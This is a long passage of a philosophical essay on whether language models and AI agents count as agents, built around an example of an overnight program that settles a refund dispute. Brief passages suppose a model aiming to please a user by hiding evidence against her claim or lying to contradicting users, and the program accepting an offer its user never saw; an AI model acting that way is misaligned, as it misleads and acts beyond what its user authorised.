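Strasser and Wilby have a reply to the worry about toy cars. Their minimal approach drops the requirement that an agent have a rich web of connected beliefs, but it draws on theories in which the participants still have states that represent something, which probably excludes the toy car. On this approach, Ana had a junior partner only if the model's internal states represent things, and we cannot determine this from a theory of joint action.

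### A conclusion that no member reached

Joint action does not itself create a new agent, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their view, a group qualifies if it has goals and something that works as a picture of how things are, acts sensibly on both, and revises that picture when the evidence changes.

That could still be a roundabout way of describing what the members think and do. Pettit's answer relies on voting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, three colleagues who have landed in Chicago must decide whether to take the train from the airport. They agree to take it only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough, and they vote on each condition.

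| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague rejects the train for a different reason, so all three oppose it in a direct vote. But the group has also decided, by two to one each time, that the train is safe, quick and scenic enough. If it sticks to those answers, it must take the train. A group that reasons this way can reach a conclusion none of its members holds, which Pettit takes as a sign that the group has a mind of its own.

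If a language model takes C's place and casts the same votes, the group still reaches the same conclusion, so a group can reason in this way with a model as a voter. But three coin tosses could also have produced C's votes. A coin would make the group worse at responding to evidence, though the group's conclusion would still differ from A's and B's. The example therefore gives no reason to think that the model is an agent.

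Ana and a chatbot cannot reproduce the case by majority vote. A pair accepts a point only when both members accept it, so if the pair accepts every point, both members also accept the conclusion. The pair could reach a conclusion that neither member holds if they divided up the questions. Suppose a complaint is worth making only if the provider received the router and the contract entitles Ana to a refund. Ana answers the question about the router and the chatbot answers the one about the contract. Ana is sure that the router arrived but thinks the contract doesn't entitle her to a refund. The chatbot finds that it does, but finds no proof that the router arrived. Each would separately conclude that she should drop the matter, but their combined answers favour complaining.

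The gap doesn't last, though. If Ana trusts the chatbot about the contract, she now accepts both points and wants to complain. If she doesn't trust it, she closes the window. Nothing binds the pair to a conclusion that she rejects. Bratman gives another reason to doubt that such a pair is an agent. He thinks anything with intentions must also have a fairly coherent web of other attitudes, and people who act together often share only a few. He is willing to call them a group that causes things, but not normally one that intends them.

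*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) defends the more generous view that a person and a machine form a genuine collective agent when their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable, even though they share no consciousness. But a driver and a satellite navigation system seem to meet these criteria on every trip. The device is set to the driver's destination, it supplies the route while she steers, and the two interact until she arrives. It seems excessive to say that they form a new agent each time.

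### Companies with models in them

A company that uses models is a much better candidate for a new agent than one person using a model. Suppose that Ana's provider uses one model to check whether customers have returned their equipment and another to interpret contracts, and that a fixed rule combines their answers. The provider could reject her claim even if every employee who saw the file would have paid it. Unlike Ana, who can close the window, the employees have to follow the rule.

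Critics of Pettit reply that a group's consistency may come from its members, each of whom intends the group to stay consistent. If so, their intentions explain the consistency, and there is no need to attribute a mind to the group. Automation makes this reply a little harder to defend, because the employees at the desk may not intend consistency or even know the rule. But the managers who introduced the rule presumably intended it to produce consistent decisions. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, goes further and asks whether groups really exist, contrasting List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

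If the provider is an agent, the models might be part of it or equipment that its human members use. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that in many mixed groups the human members alone would not form an agent. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, probably don't form an agent of their own. The same may be true of the people at the complaints desk, since without the software they have no common procedure for deciding claims. But the desk also depends on electricity, which nobody counts as a member. To show that the models belong to the group, one would have to show that they play a role in its reasoning, not just that the group depends on them.

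Belonging to a group agent may require less than acting jointly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American graduate student whose research is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. The student contributes to that effort but cares only about a career and a mortgage. If a person can be part of a group agent without sharing its aim, perhaps a model with no aims can be too. In that case, the company's decision to reject Ana's claim would not be evidence that the model decided anything.

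In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems to companies, treating both as goal-directed, non-human agents that affect the social world. If he is right, a model might be an agent in the way a company is, but without Ana or anyone else as a member.

### A collaborative agent with a human component

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), argues more directly that a person and a model make up one agent. Van Lier was replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had described language models as agents without intelligence. Van Lier argues that a model cannot produce a meaningful text alone, because someone has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and know what to correct. The text is therefore a co-production. Since only agents can act, van Lier concludes that the model and its user form a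 collaborative agent that produces the text, and that this agent has intelligence because its human component does.

The idea comes from Sven Nyholm's work on automated cars and weapons. He describes a "collaborative agency" in which some participants work under the supervision and authority of others. Van Lier therefore considers current language models agents only as dependent parts of such a collaboration.

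Ana's second evening fits this description well, but it doesn't follow that she and the model formed one agent, just as two people carrying a sofa don't necessarily form one. Van Lier also holds that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It was up to Ana whether to send the letter, keep the threat or start again. Her supervision makes the collaboration intelligent, but it also makes it hard to find anything that was up to the pair but not to her.

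Overnight, the program produces meaningful messages and corrects course without anyone reading them. Van Lier's argument depended on how people used chatbots in 2023, and it gives little reason to count a human as part of a process that no human supervises. Ana wrote the prompt, but giving a taxi driver an address doesn't make a passenger part of whatever decides which lane to take. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) later proposed a threshold for artificial agents that doesn't mention a human partner. They require that a system's history, its adaptable range of behaviour and its surroundings always influence its actions and goals.

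### Agency spread over a network

Other writers think we should look for agency in a wider network rather than in one or two agents. In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio (2025) objects that discussions of language models treat agency as a property of individuals and take humans as the standard. Puzio proposes looking at a network that includes human workers, large technology companies, machines and the natural environment. Puzio also stresses that language models, though they seem immaterial, depend on physical production, reach people through devices and affect people's bodies.

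Puzio draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology associated with Bruno Latour. Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including hammers, baskets and door closers. On this approach, the network behind Ana's settlement also includes the people whose complaints appeared in the training text, the workers who rated the model's answers and the data centre that ran it overnight.

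All of them contributed, but making a difference is agency only in the weakest sense, which even fire has. Van Lier objects to an equally broad definition by Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who themselves say that it makes no distinction between a man called Jan and an earthquake. If both are agents, "agent" means no more than "cause". Someone who rated practice letters two years ago helped cause the settlement without ever hearing of Ana, but it would be strange to say that this person accepted the provider's offer. Puzio does stress that the members of a network have different kinds of agency, but to apply that point to Ana's case, we would have to say which kind the program has, which is the question we are trying to answer.

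Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), also deny that agency is a property of individuals, but they don't extend agency to hammers. They criticise actor-network theory for neglecting power and accountability, and warn that crediting machines with agency can draw attention away from the people who control them. They see agency as a status that people give to one another in their dealings, and think it makes no sense apart from practices of holding each other to account.

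Timaite and Castelle describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability, which they take from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame one's behaviour and recognise one's rights and duties to act. Timaite and Castelle examine six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six involve control and the design of behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any element of accountability, namely obligation.

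On Ana's third evening, the program had much of the flexibility, since it determined which messages went out and adjusted them to the provider's replies, but it had hardly any accountability. Ana could write it an angry message, and the harness could save that message in its notes, but she would not think the program owed her an apology. Timaite and Castelle test this intuition by asking whether people would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. If anyone had to answer for the settlement, it would be Ana or one of the companies.

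Their account also fits the fact that words count as an acceptance only if others recognise someone's standing to accept. If a neighbour's child had typed the fourth message on Ana's laptop as a joke, the child would not have accepted anything on her own behalf. So who accepted the 40 euros depends partly on how people treat the message. The provider treated it as Ana's, and in that sense she accepted an offer she had never seen.

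But how people treat the program doesn't determine what, if anything, weighed the offer and chose to take it. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, but holding the pigs accountable didn't give them any new ability to decide. Timaite and Castelle accept that models are agents for researchers who treat them as capable of deceiving people, and not for others. This makes sense if agency is a status that depends on who is giving it, but if agency is a capacity, the program cannot have it for one observer and lack it for another.

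## The view that the model itself is an agent

Some philosophers think that a language model, or an AI agent built around one, can act without a human partner, but they set very different standards for agency. The least demanding standards require only that a system respond to its surroundings and adapt. Others require beliefs and desires, a history of learning from consequences, or the ability to reflect on reasons.

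### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, whose idea of agents without intelligence van Lier set out to answer, sets the lowest bar. He and Jeff Sanders narrow their broad definition, the one that covers even earthquakes, with three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment affect each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without an immediate push from outside.
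- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it responds.

The overnight program seems to meet all three criteria. It exchanges messages with the provider, its harness can start a run on a timer without a new message, and a note saved at midnight can change how it replies at 3 a.m. The bare network meets them less well, because it computes only when the harness calls it and its weights stay fixed. Floridi and Sanders can accept both verdicts, since they judge a system at a chosen level of detail. Someone who sees only the messages sees the program's way of responding change during the night, while someone who examines the weights sees a fixed procedure running on a growing text.

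But a heating control that learns when a family gets up also meets the three conditions, and few people would say that it does anything for a reason. Floridi can accept this, since he never claimed that agents need reasons. His account distinguishes the program from a pencil, but it does not settle whether anything had a reason to accept half the money.

### The intentional stance

On the standard account of action, reasons consist of beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a generous test for having them, which he called the intentional stance. To take this stance towards something, you treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For example, any chess player can predict that a chess program will capture an undefended queen, by assuming that it wants to win and knows where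 the pieces are. Nobody can predict the program's next move by following the electrical currents in the computer.

Interpretationists, who include Dennett and Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other, without reference to what is inside the system. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

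The stance works well on Ana's program. Someone who knew only her instruction could predict that the program would look for proof of the return, write to the provider and answer the offer, whereas they could predict nothing from a printout of the weights.

However, the stance also seems to work on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is 18. If thermostats have beliefs, it means little that language models have them too. Dennett was willing to accept such cases, but an interpretationist can also reply that attributing beliefs is justified only when it helps predict behavior. A thermostat's metal strip bends in the cold and closes a switch, and anyone who knows this can already predict everything the thermostat will do. Dung similarly argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that saying a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing,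 because the calculator doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

A second reply is based on the range of a system's possible actions or beliefs. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that a thermostat can only choose the heater's output, while most people can choose among many physical and verbal actions. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes a similar comparison between chess computers and language models. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern one game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost everything people can put into words and can combine to guide what an AI agent does.

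On both replies, the difference is one of degree. Shevlin accepts this and thinks human beliefs vary as well. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't connect this with the rest of what they think, for example by working out who made the switch. Some philosophers therefore place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination. A model's states might similarly resemble beliefs in some respects, such as guiding inferences, but not in others, such as lasting for years.

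Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a shorter argument, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. People constantly say, and mean literally, that chatbots answer questions. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so anyone entitled to say that a chatbot answered is also entitled to say that it has beliefs and intentions. This argument relies heavily on ordinary speech. A critic can accept that chatbots "answer" in whatever sense a search engine does, but deny that answering in this sense requires a belief.

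### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people reject all talk of language models as agents because they think next-token prediction already explains every word a model produces. Shevlin calls this the "mindless machines" view, the first of his three frameworks.

His reply draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that researchers can describe most information-processing systems at three levels. Shevlin illustrates them with the way people sense temperature. The first level is the purpose, which is to monitor whether it is too hot or too cold. The second is the procedure, which compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells. The third is the physical parts, including nerves in the skin and regions of the brain. These descriptions can all be true at once, and none of them shows that the person has no beliefs about the weather. Likewise, a complete account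 of the nerve cells in Ana's brother would not show that he had no reason to help her.

Millière and Buckner identify a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy". People conclude that a network only predicts text because its developer first trained it to do that. This ignores the later training and confuses the training target with what the system learned to do.

Shevlin's reply removes an obstacle but provides no evidence that models have beliefs, because a complete physical description of a stone doesn't rule out beliefs either. He also concedes that mechanism sometimes matters. Some people who report having no mental images can still judge whether two shapes match when one is rotated. We don't conclude that they must have images, because our concept of a mental image covers how someone does the task as well as the result. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep". He thinks belief and desire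 are relatively "shallow" and depend more on patterns of behaviour, though some of his opponents define belief by features of human psychology that a model is unlikely to share.

He is much more cautious about models' answers to questions about their inner lives. Human writing is full of reports of feelings and wishes, so a network trained on it would produce such reports whether or not they were true. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's offices, Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". If Ana's program wrote in its notes that it wanted to help her, the note would be poor evidence of a desire, and the program's persistence in writing to the provider would be better evidence.

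### What researchers have found inside the networks

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that behaviour alone is not enough for belief. On their view, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing the system's behaviour. This makes it relevant whether anything in a network has meaning except by human convention, a question the tool view left open.

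Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board.

- Carrying information: the researchers built a probe, a separate program that tries to read facts off a network's internal activity. It identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.
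- Causing behaviour: a clever probe might have worked out the board for itself from a record of the moves. So the researchers edited the network's activity to stand for a different board, and its predicted moves changed to suit that board.
- Supporting sensible reasoning: every game opens with one of four moves. A network trained on games with only three of these openings did equally well on games with the fourth.
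- Matching structure: in a separate experiment, GPT-3 saw a few examples of north and east in grids of numbers, and could then identify south and west. This suggests that its states for the directions are related to one another much as the directions are.
- Coming from selection: training keeps the weights that reduce error, as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive.

The evidence from editing is the most important because it distinguishes the network from Keshet's thermometer, whose reading only people use. Othello-GPT itself uses the states that track the board, and nobody assigned those states a meaning. This makes it hard to maintain that all the meaning in a network comes from human readers. Keshet could still object that the board means nothing to the network, in the sense that nothing is at stake for it, but this is a different requirement, closer to the enactive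 one.

Other researchers, however, found that Othello-GPT relies partly on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Millière and Buckner add that nobody has shown that it plays out future moves to find a way to win. But research on larger models has found something more like planning. Anthropic's researchers traced the computations in one of its Claude models as it wrote poetry and found that it activated candidate rhymes before producing the line that led up to them.

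A model may also represent a fact without believing it. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief-like state be accurate, cohere with other such states, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model produces. In another paper they tested probes meant to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. They may have picked up on something like "simple sentence of the kind found in Wikipedia". The probes therefore hadn't found beliefs, though the model may still have had some.

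### Stable aims, and what ChatGPT might want

Something can represent the world without having goals, as a map does. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore add a second test, whether a model has stable dispositions to act in pursuit of goals, and they are much less confident that models pass it.

Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the split. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an older version of ChatGPT tended to propose more generous splits if it had already played the responder. A newer version tended to ask for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can reason about other players. But it could also be evidence against stable aims, since a player with stable aims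 might not change what it offers or accepts after switching roles.

Goldstein and Levinstein find AI agents that write software more impressive. These programs divide a large job into parts, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such a program believes the code contains an error and wants to remove it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: the user supplies the goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the model's tendencies come from several layers of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The complication about memory is weaker than it was, given products such as OpenAI's Dots.

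They see instability as the most serious threat. A small change in a request's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Perrier and Bennett (2025) use similar problems in *Position* to argue that AI agents are not "normal agents" that can sustain coherent goals, because they inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them.

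Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible answers. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem from Monday. This leaves open which thing the agent would be. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces different behaviour in different conversations. A model that agreed with two users who contradicted each other would then have a steady aim and be lying to at least one of them. This second answer is risky because almost any inconsistency could be explained as an attempt to please somebody. It is useful only if it predicts what the model will do in untested cases.

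*What does ChatGPT want?*, a manuscript by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, is an interpretationist guide to that question. Researchers have proposed several answers. Dung thinks the best way to predict sufficiently complex language models is to attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest the goal of pleasing the user. Shevlin says he can predict ChatGPT's replies by treating it as an assistant that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless.

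These aims would lead to different behavior if Ana's program found an email showing that she had never returned the router. A program that aimed to please her might press the claim anyway, or at least not mention the email. An honest assistant would tell her about it. It is unclear what a program that aimed to predict text would do, and that aim is an odd one to attribute to a model once reinforcement learning has trained it for something else.

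In Shevlin's second framework, the wants might belong only to a character that the model plays. He cites Goldstein and Lederman's manuscript in discussing the framework's main difficulty. An actor can play an angry man without being angry, but only because the actor intends to play the part. If the model has no intentions, something else has to explain why its character behaves so consistently. Shevlin considers whether human writing and later training could explain this, but doubts that they can account for systems that take in new information and cooperate with others. This leads him to his third framework, in which models may be "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

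Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. On interpretationism, models' behaviour suggests that they do, but it may be too unstable. On representationalism, models have the relevant internal states, but researchers don't yet know whether these guide behaviour steadily enough to be beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question about internal states to become easier to answer, because people can inspect everything inside a network but not inside a brain.

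### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, ties agency to a system's history. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts only if it has learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings through an internal state that tracks that feature. If a bird tries red pellets, likes them and comes to peck at them whenever it sees them, its pecking is an action. A thermostat's switching is not, because the manufacturer built in the connection between cold and heating. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, is not acting either when it changes colour at the height of summer.

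Dretske's condition excludes the thermostat but includes AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it by supervised learning, which meant showing it pictures, comparing its answers with the correct labels and adjusting its weights. Butlin thinks it would be strange to call AlexNet an agent. Performing a function does not make it one, since a heart also performs a function.

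He finds the missing ingredient in reinforcement learning. A system that learns to play a video game this way receives no correct answers, only points. Its moves also affect what it sees next, so a move that earns nothing now may be worth making because of what it leads to. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

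R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a system is learning to handle complaints, and asking for a receipt number earns nothing but leads to a situation where the best action is estimated at 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for asking is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for asking goes up. Over many rounds, the reward for the refund raises the estimates for the earlier steps that made it possible.

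Butlin calls the result of reinforcement learning instrumental behaviour, meaning that the system produces an output because such outputs contribute to later success. He thinks this makes the system an agent. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* also treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems.

The first stage of a language model's training resembles AlexNet's. The text already exists, so the network's guess about one word has no effect on the next. During reinforcement learning, however, each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, and the answer may be scored only once it is complete, so training can reward an early sentence for making a good ending possible. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin's later work on AI agents built from language models implies that many of them arguably qualify as agents,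 particularly if developers have trained them on human preferences or added memory.

The results a language model learns to bring about depend on what its developer scored. A chatbot rewarded for single replies has learned to write letters that rate well, whether or not they get anyone a refund. A program trained on long tasks and scored on completing them has learned to search before it writes and to check before it sends. Ana's overnight program comes closer than the chatbot to acting for the sake of results outside the text.

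Because Butlin's account relies on history, it has the awkward consequence that two networks could behave the same way but only one be an agent. If a developer trained a second network by supervised learning to copy the first one's outputs, both would send the provider the same four messages, but only the first would have learned from consequences. Dennett raised a similar objection to Dretske, asking why the right connections must come from learning when evolution or design could also produce them. Butlin can reply that functions depend on history too, since a heart is for pumping blood because of what hearts did for our ancestors. Still, we could tell whether Ana's brother was bargaining now without knowing how he had learned to bargain, even if he had forgotten it himself.

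Butlin also separates agency from desire. Millière and Buckner report that he thinks a system with desires must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Designers specify the goals of most AI agents, so on his view these systems can be agents without desires. This position is possible, but it conflicts with the standard account, on which every action is caused partly by a desire. If Butlin is right about both points, the program acted when it accepted the offer, but not in Davidson's sense.

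### Foreseeing the result

A system can learn that an action is worth taking without knowing what it will cause. Psychologists test for this by training an animal to work for a certain food and then making the food unattractive. If the animal keeps working as before, it was acting out of habit. Dung reserves a higher level of goal-directedness for systems that represent the likely outcomes of their actions and how good those outcomes would be, and choose accordingly. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats something similar as the essential property of every agent, which must be able to model what would happen if it took different actions.

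Q-learning by itself doesn't meet this standard, because it stores the value of actions but doesn't represent their results. A language model might meet it. If Ana sent the program a message saying that the provider had already repaid her, the program would probably stop, so it isn't merely repeating a trained routine. It might also write "if we refuse, they may offer more" before it replies. But Millière and Buckner warn that such written reasoning may not be what produces the answer, since researchers have found that its validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

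### Agency in degrees

Faced with so many standards, Dung declines to choose one. He describes agency along five dimensions, most of which correspond to an existing theory, and a system can score high on one and low on another. Applied to Ana's second and third evenings, they give roughly these results:

| Dimension | What it takes | Chatbot | Overnight program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeps aiming for certain states despite disturbances | Yes, at a minimal level | Yes |
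| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour; at higher levels, learns and develops new goals | No, it waits for a prompt | Some, after Ana's first instruction |
| Efficacy | Affects the world without someone else's help | No, Ana has to send the letter | Yes, through email |
| Planning | Makes decisions that build on one another over time | Limited | Yes, for at least a night |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | Disputed | Disputed |

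Dung gives ChatGPT low marks for autonomy and efficacy because it only produces text when someone asks. This was a fair description of a chatbot, but as the overnight program shows, a harness can greatly change a system's agency profile without changing the network.

A person who is paralysed except for the eyes has little efficacy in Dung's sense, and he accepts that such a person's agency is diminished. Ana could do something similar to the program by requiring her approval for every message. It would still search, plan and draft as before. It seems more natural to say that she had limited the program's power than that she had made it less of an agent. Efficacy may therefore measure what an agent can get done rather than how much of an agent it is.

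Dung's account still allows a yes-or-no answer. He treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for the other four dimensions and, following Dennett, attributes it to any system whose behavior is easier to predict or understand when we ascribe goals to it. Bacteria and chess programs meet this condition, and so does Ana's program. Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that the program qualifies because it doesn't sustain itself. Dung can reply that staying alive is only one of many goals a system might have. However, his account often provides no way to rank two agents. A cat is more autonomous than the program because it acquires new preferences during its life and needs no instructions, but it probably can't plan a correspondence.

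*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that Joyce Chai and Peter Railton updated in July 2026, also places agents in a space of several dimensions. It lists seven capacities:

1. Representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
2. Having goals and directing resources towards them.
3. Estimating how valuable the results of each action would be.
4. Choosing and starting an action on that basis.
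5. Planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it.
6. Learning when results differ from expectations.
7. Doing all this more or less without outside control.

The capacities support one another. For example, a system that expects a certain result can learn from being wrong, and what it learns improves its next plan. Chai and Railton attribute almost no agency to a motion-sensitive light switch, since it only produces a fixed response to a stimulus. The same would go for a thermostat. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks for dust is a modest agent. The larva of a sponge, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, is another modest agent. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in it directs the movement.

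For language models, Chai and Railton distinguish the network from the system around it. A model alone can act only in response to prompts. But if someone asks an AI agent to buy a cinema ticket, it might look up the films showing nearby, read reviews, recall what the person has liked before and buy the ticket, without instructions for each step. Ana's program worked in much the same way.

### Borrowed goals

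In both cases, a person supplied the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that the desires we attribute to AI agents are "parasitic on explicit instructions". If so, saying that the program wants a refund only repeats what Ana typed. Chai and Railton agree that operators mostly set the goals of current systems. But they don't think an agent's goals must come from outside, and they point out that people and other animals revise their goals as well as their means.

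The objection fails because Ana's instruction isn't enough to explain what happened overnight. It explains why the program sought a refund, but not why it looked for the receipt first or why it took half the money when it could have asked again. To predict those choices, one has to know what result the program treated as good enough, and Ana never told it what to accept.

It also doesn't explain why the program acted on Ana's instruction at all. If she wrote to a stranger asking him to get her money back, he would probably do nothing. Her brother would adopt her goal because he already wants to help her. Before Ana typed anything, the program likewise had a disposition to carry out its users' tasks, which came from training and was in place for thousands of other users. If this disposition is a goal, then the refund was a means to it, and the program borrowed from Ana only the goal of getting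 the refund.

A critic can correctly answer that the developers supplied this disposition too, but that returns the argument to whether an agent must originate its own ends. An interpretationist has a different difficulty. Knowing that a program generally does what it is told lets us predict very little until somebody gives an instruction, and then our predictions rest mostly on the instruction. Ana's brother might tell her that 80 euros isn't worth a night's work, but a program that would pursue any harmless goal equally well gives us little reason to attribute a particular goal to it before she types. How it handles the choices she left open, such as whether to settle for half, is better evidence.

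## Which thing the agent would be

In "The model accepted half the money", the subject is less definite than it sounds. Ana's brother is one human being, but "the model" could mean the weights, the file of numbers that thousands of customers use at once. It could also mean one conversation in which those weights run, the persona (the stable character, such as a helpful assistant, that the text expresses), or the whole system of model and harness.

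Which thing we count as the agent affects how we describe what happened. Suppose the provider's complaints desk uses the same model as Ana's program. If the weights are the agent, the same agent offered half the money and accepted the offer.

The number of agents also depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose one set of weights serves a thousand conversations for 400 customers, and the software around the model keeps separate notes for each customer. There is one agent if the agent is the weights, a thousand if it is each conversation, and 400 if it is the model together with one customer's notes.

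| Candidate | What persists | How long it could hold a goal | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed | For years, but only a general goal | 1 |
| One conversation | The text, and the internal states computed from it | Until the conversation ends | 1,000 |
| Persona | A recurring pattern of traits and values | As long as the pattern recurs | 1 if the same persona counts once across conversations, otherwise at least 1,000 |
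| Model with harness | Notes, tools and permissions | As long as the notes reach the model | 400 |

### The weights

A general goal could last for years in a model's weights, because they contain whatever training produced, including the disposition to carry out users' tasks. This is one clear advantage of treating the weights as the agent, but they do nothing until a computer runs them.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections to treating the model as the agent, from David Chalmers, who co-wrote the paper about Otto's notebook. A model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing Ana talks to seems to. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. If the provider uses the same model as Ana, that model would have to want Ana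 to get 80 euros and also want the provider to keep them.

Someone who thinks the weights are the agent could say that they have one aim, to serve whoever gives the instructions, much as a lawyer serves different clients. But a lawyer who was representing both sides of a dispute could notice the conflict and withdraw. If the same weights serve the two sides in separate conversations, the weights don't change and neither conversation has access to the other, so nothing could notice the conflict.

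Treating the hardware as the agent doesn't help. Companies spread their work over many machines, so a computer in New York may handle one turn of a conversation and a computer in Texas the next. Each machine also handles many customers' conversations at once.

### One conversation

Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer to identify the agent with what they call a virtual instance, the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. This running computation can hold Ana's particular goal because her instruction is in the text.

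The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a user talks to one lasting partner throughout a conversation, and calls that partner an illusion. He argues that successive steps of the conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little to connect them the way a person's memories and intentions connect one day to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over from one step to the next. As the network processes each token, it stores sets of numbers that later steps can look up. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to the preceding text. Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. For example, one of the rhymes that Claude activated in advance was "rabbit", which steered the line towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

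Birch could answer that these states add nothing to the transcript and the weights. When a conversation moves to another server, companies usually discard the stored numbers, and the same model recomputes almost identical ones from the text. But a state that can be recomputed can still guide behaviour. The plan to end on "rabbit" guided the line before the word appeared in any transcript.

However, the states don't carry over when the model changes. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would see the same words but might plan another ending. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would then contain two minds in succession. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead holds that the "quasi-agents" people talk to are tied to the thread of memory that runs through a conversation, so one of them can continue when another model takes over.

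Companies switch models partway through a conversation, so this could matter to Ana. Suppose an expensive model writes her complaint and a cheaper one handles the reply. On Chalmers's account, the same quasi-agent asked for 80 euros and accepted 40, while on Beckmann and Butlin's, one asked and another accepted. Their account seems to explain the settlement better, because finding out why half was enough requires examining the cheaper model.

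But a conversation is often too short to be the agent Ana needs. If the harness starts a fresh prompt for every email, her four messages come from four conversations. Each conversation would be a separate agent that sent only one message, and none of them would have conducted the negotiation.

### The persona and the role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the model from the character it plays. A chatbot's prompt sets a scene, like the opening of a play, in which a helpful assistant talks to a user. The model then continues the text with what that assistant would plausibly say. On this view, the assistant has goals and beliefs in the way that fictional characters do, but the model has none.

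"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor with a script, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object should stick to it, but a chatbot may never choose one and may just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, regenerating the reply may produce a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, many characters may fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

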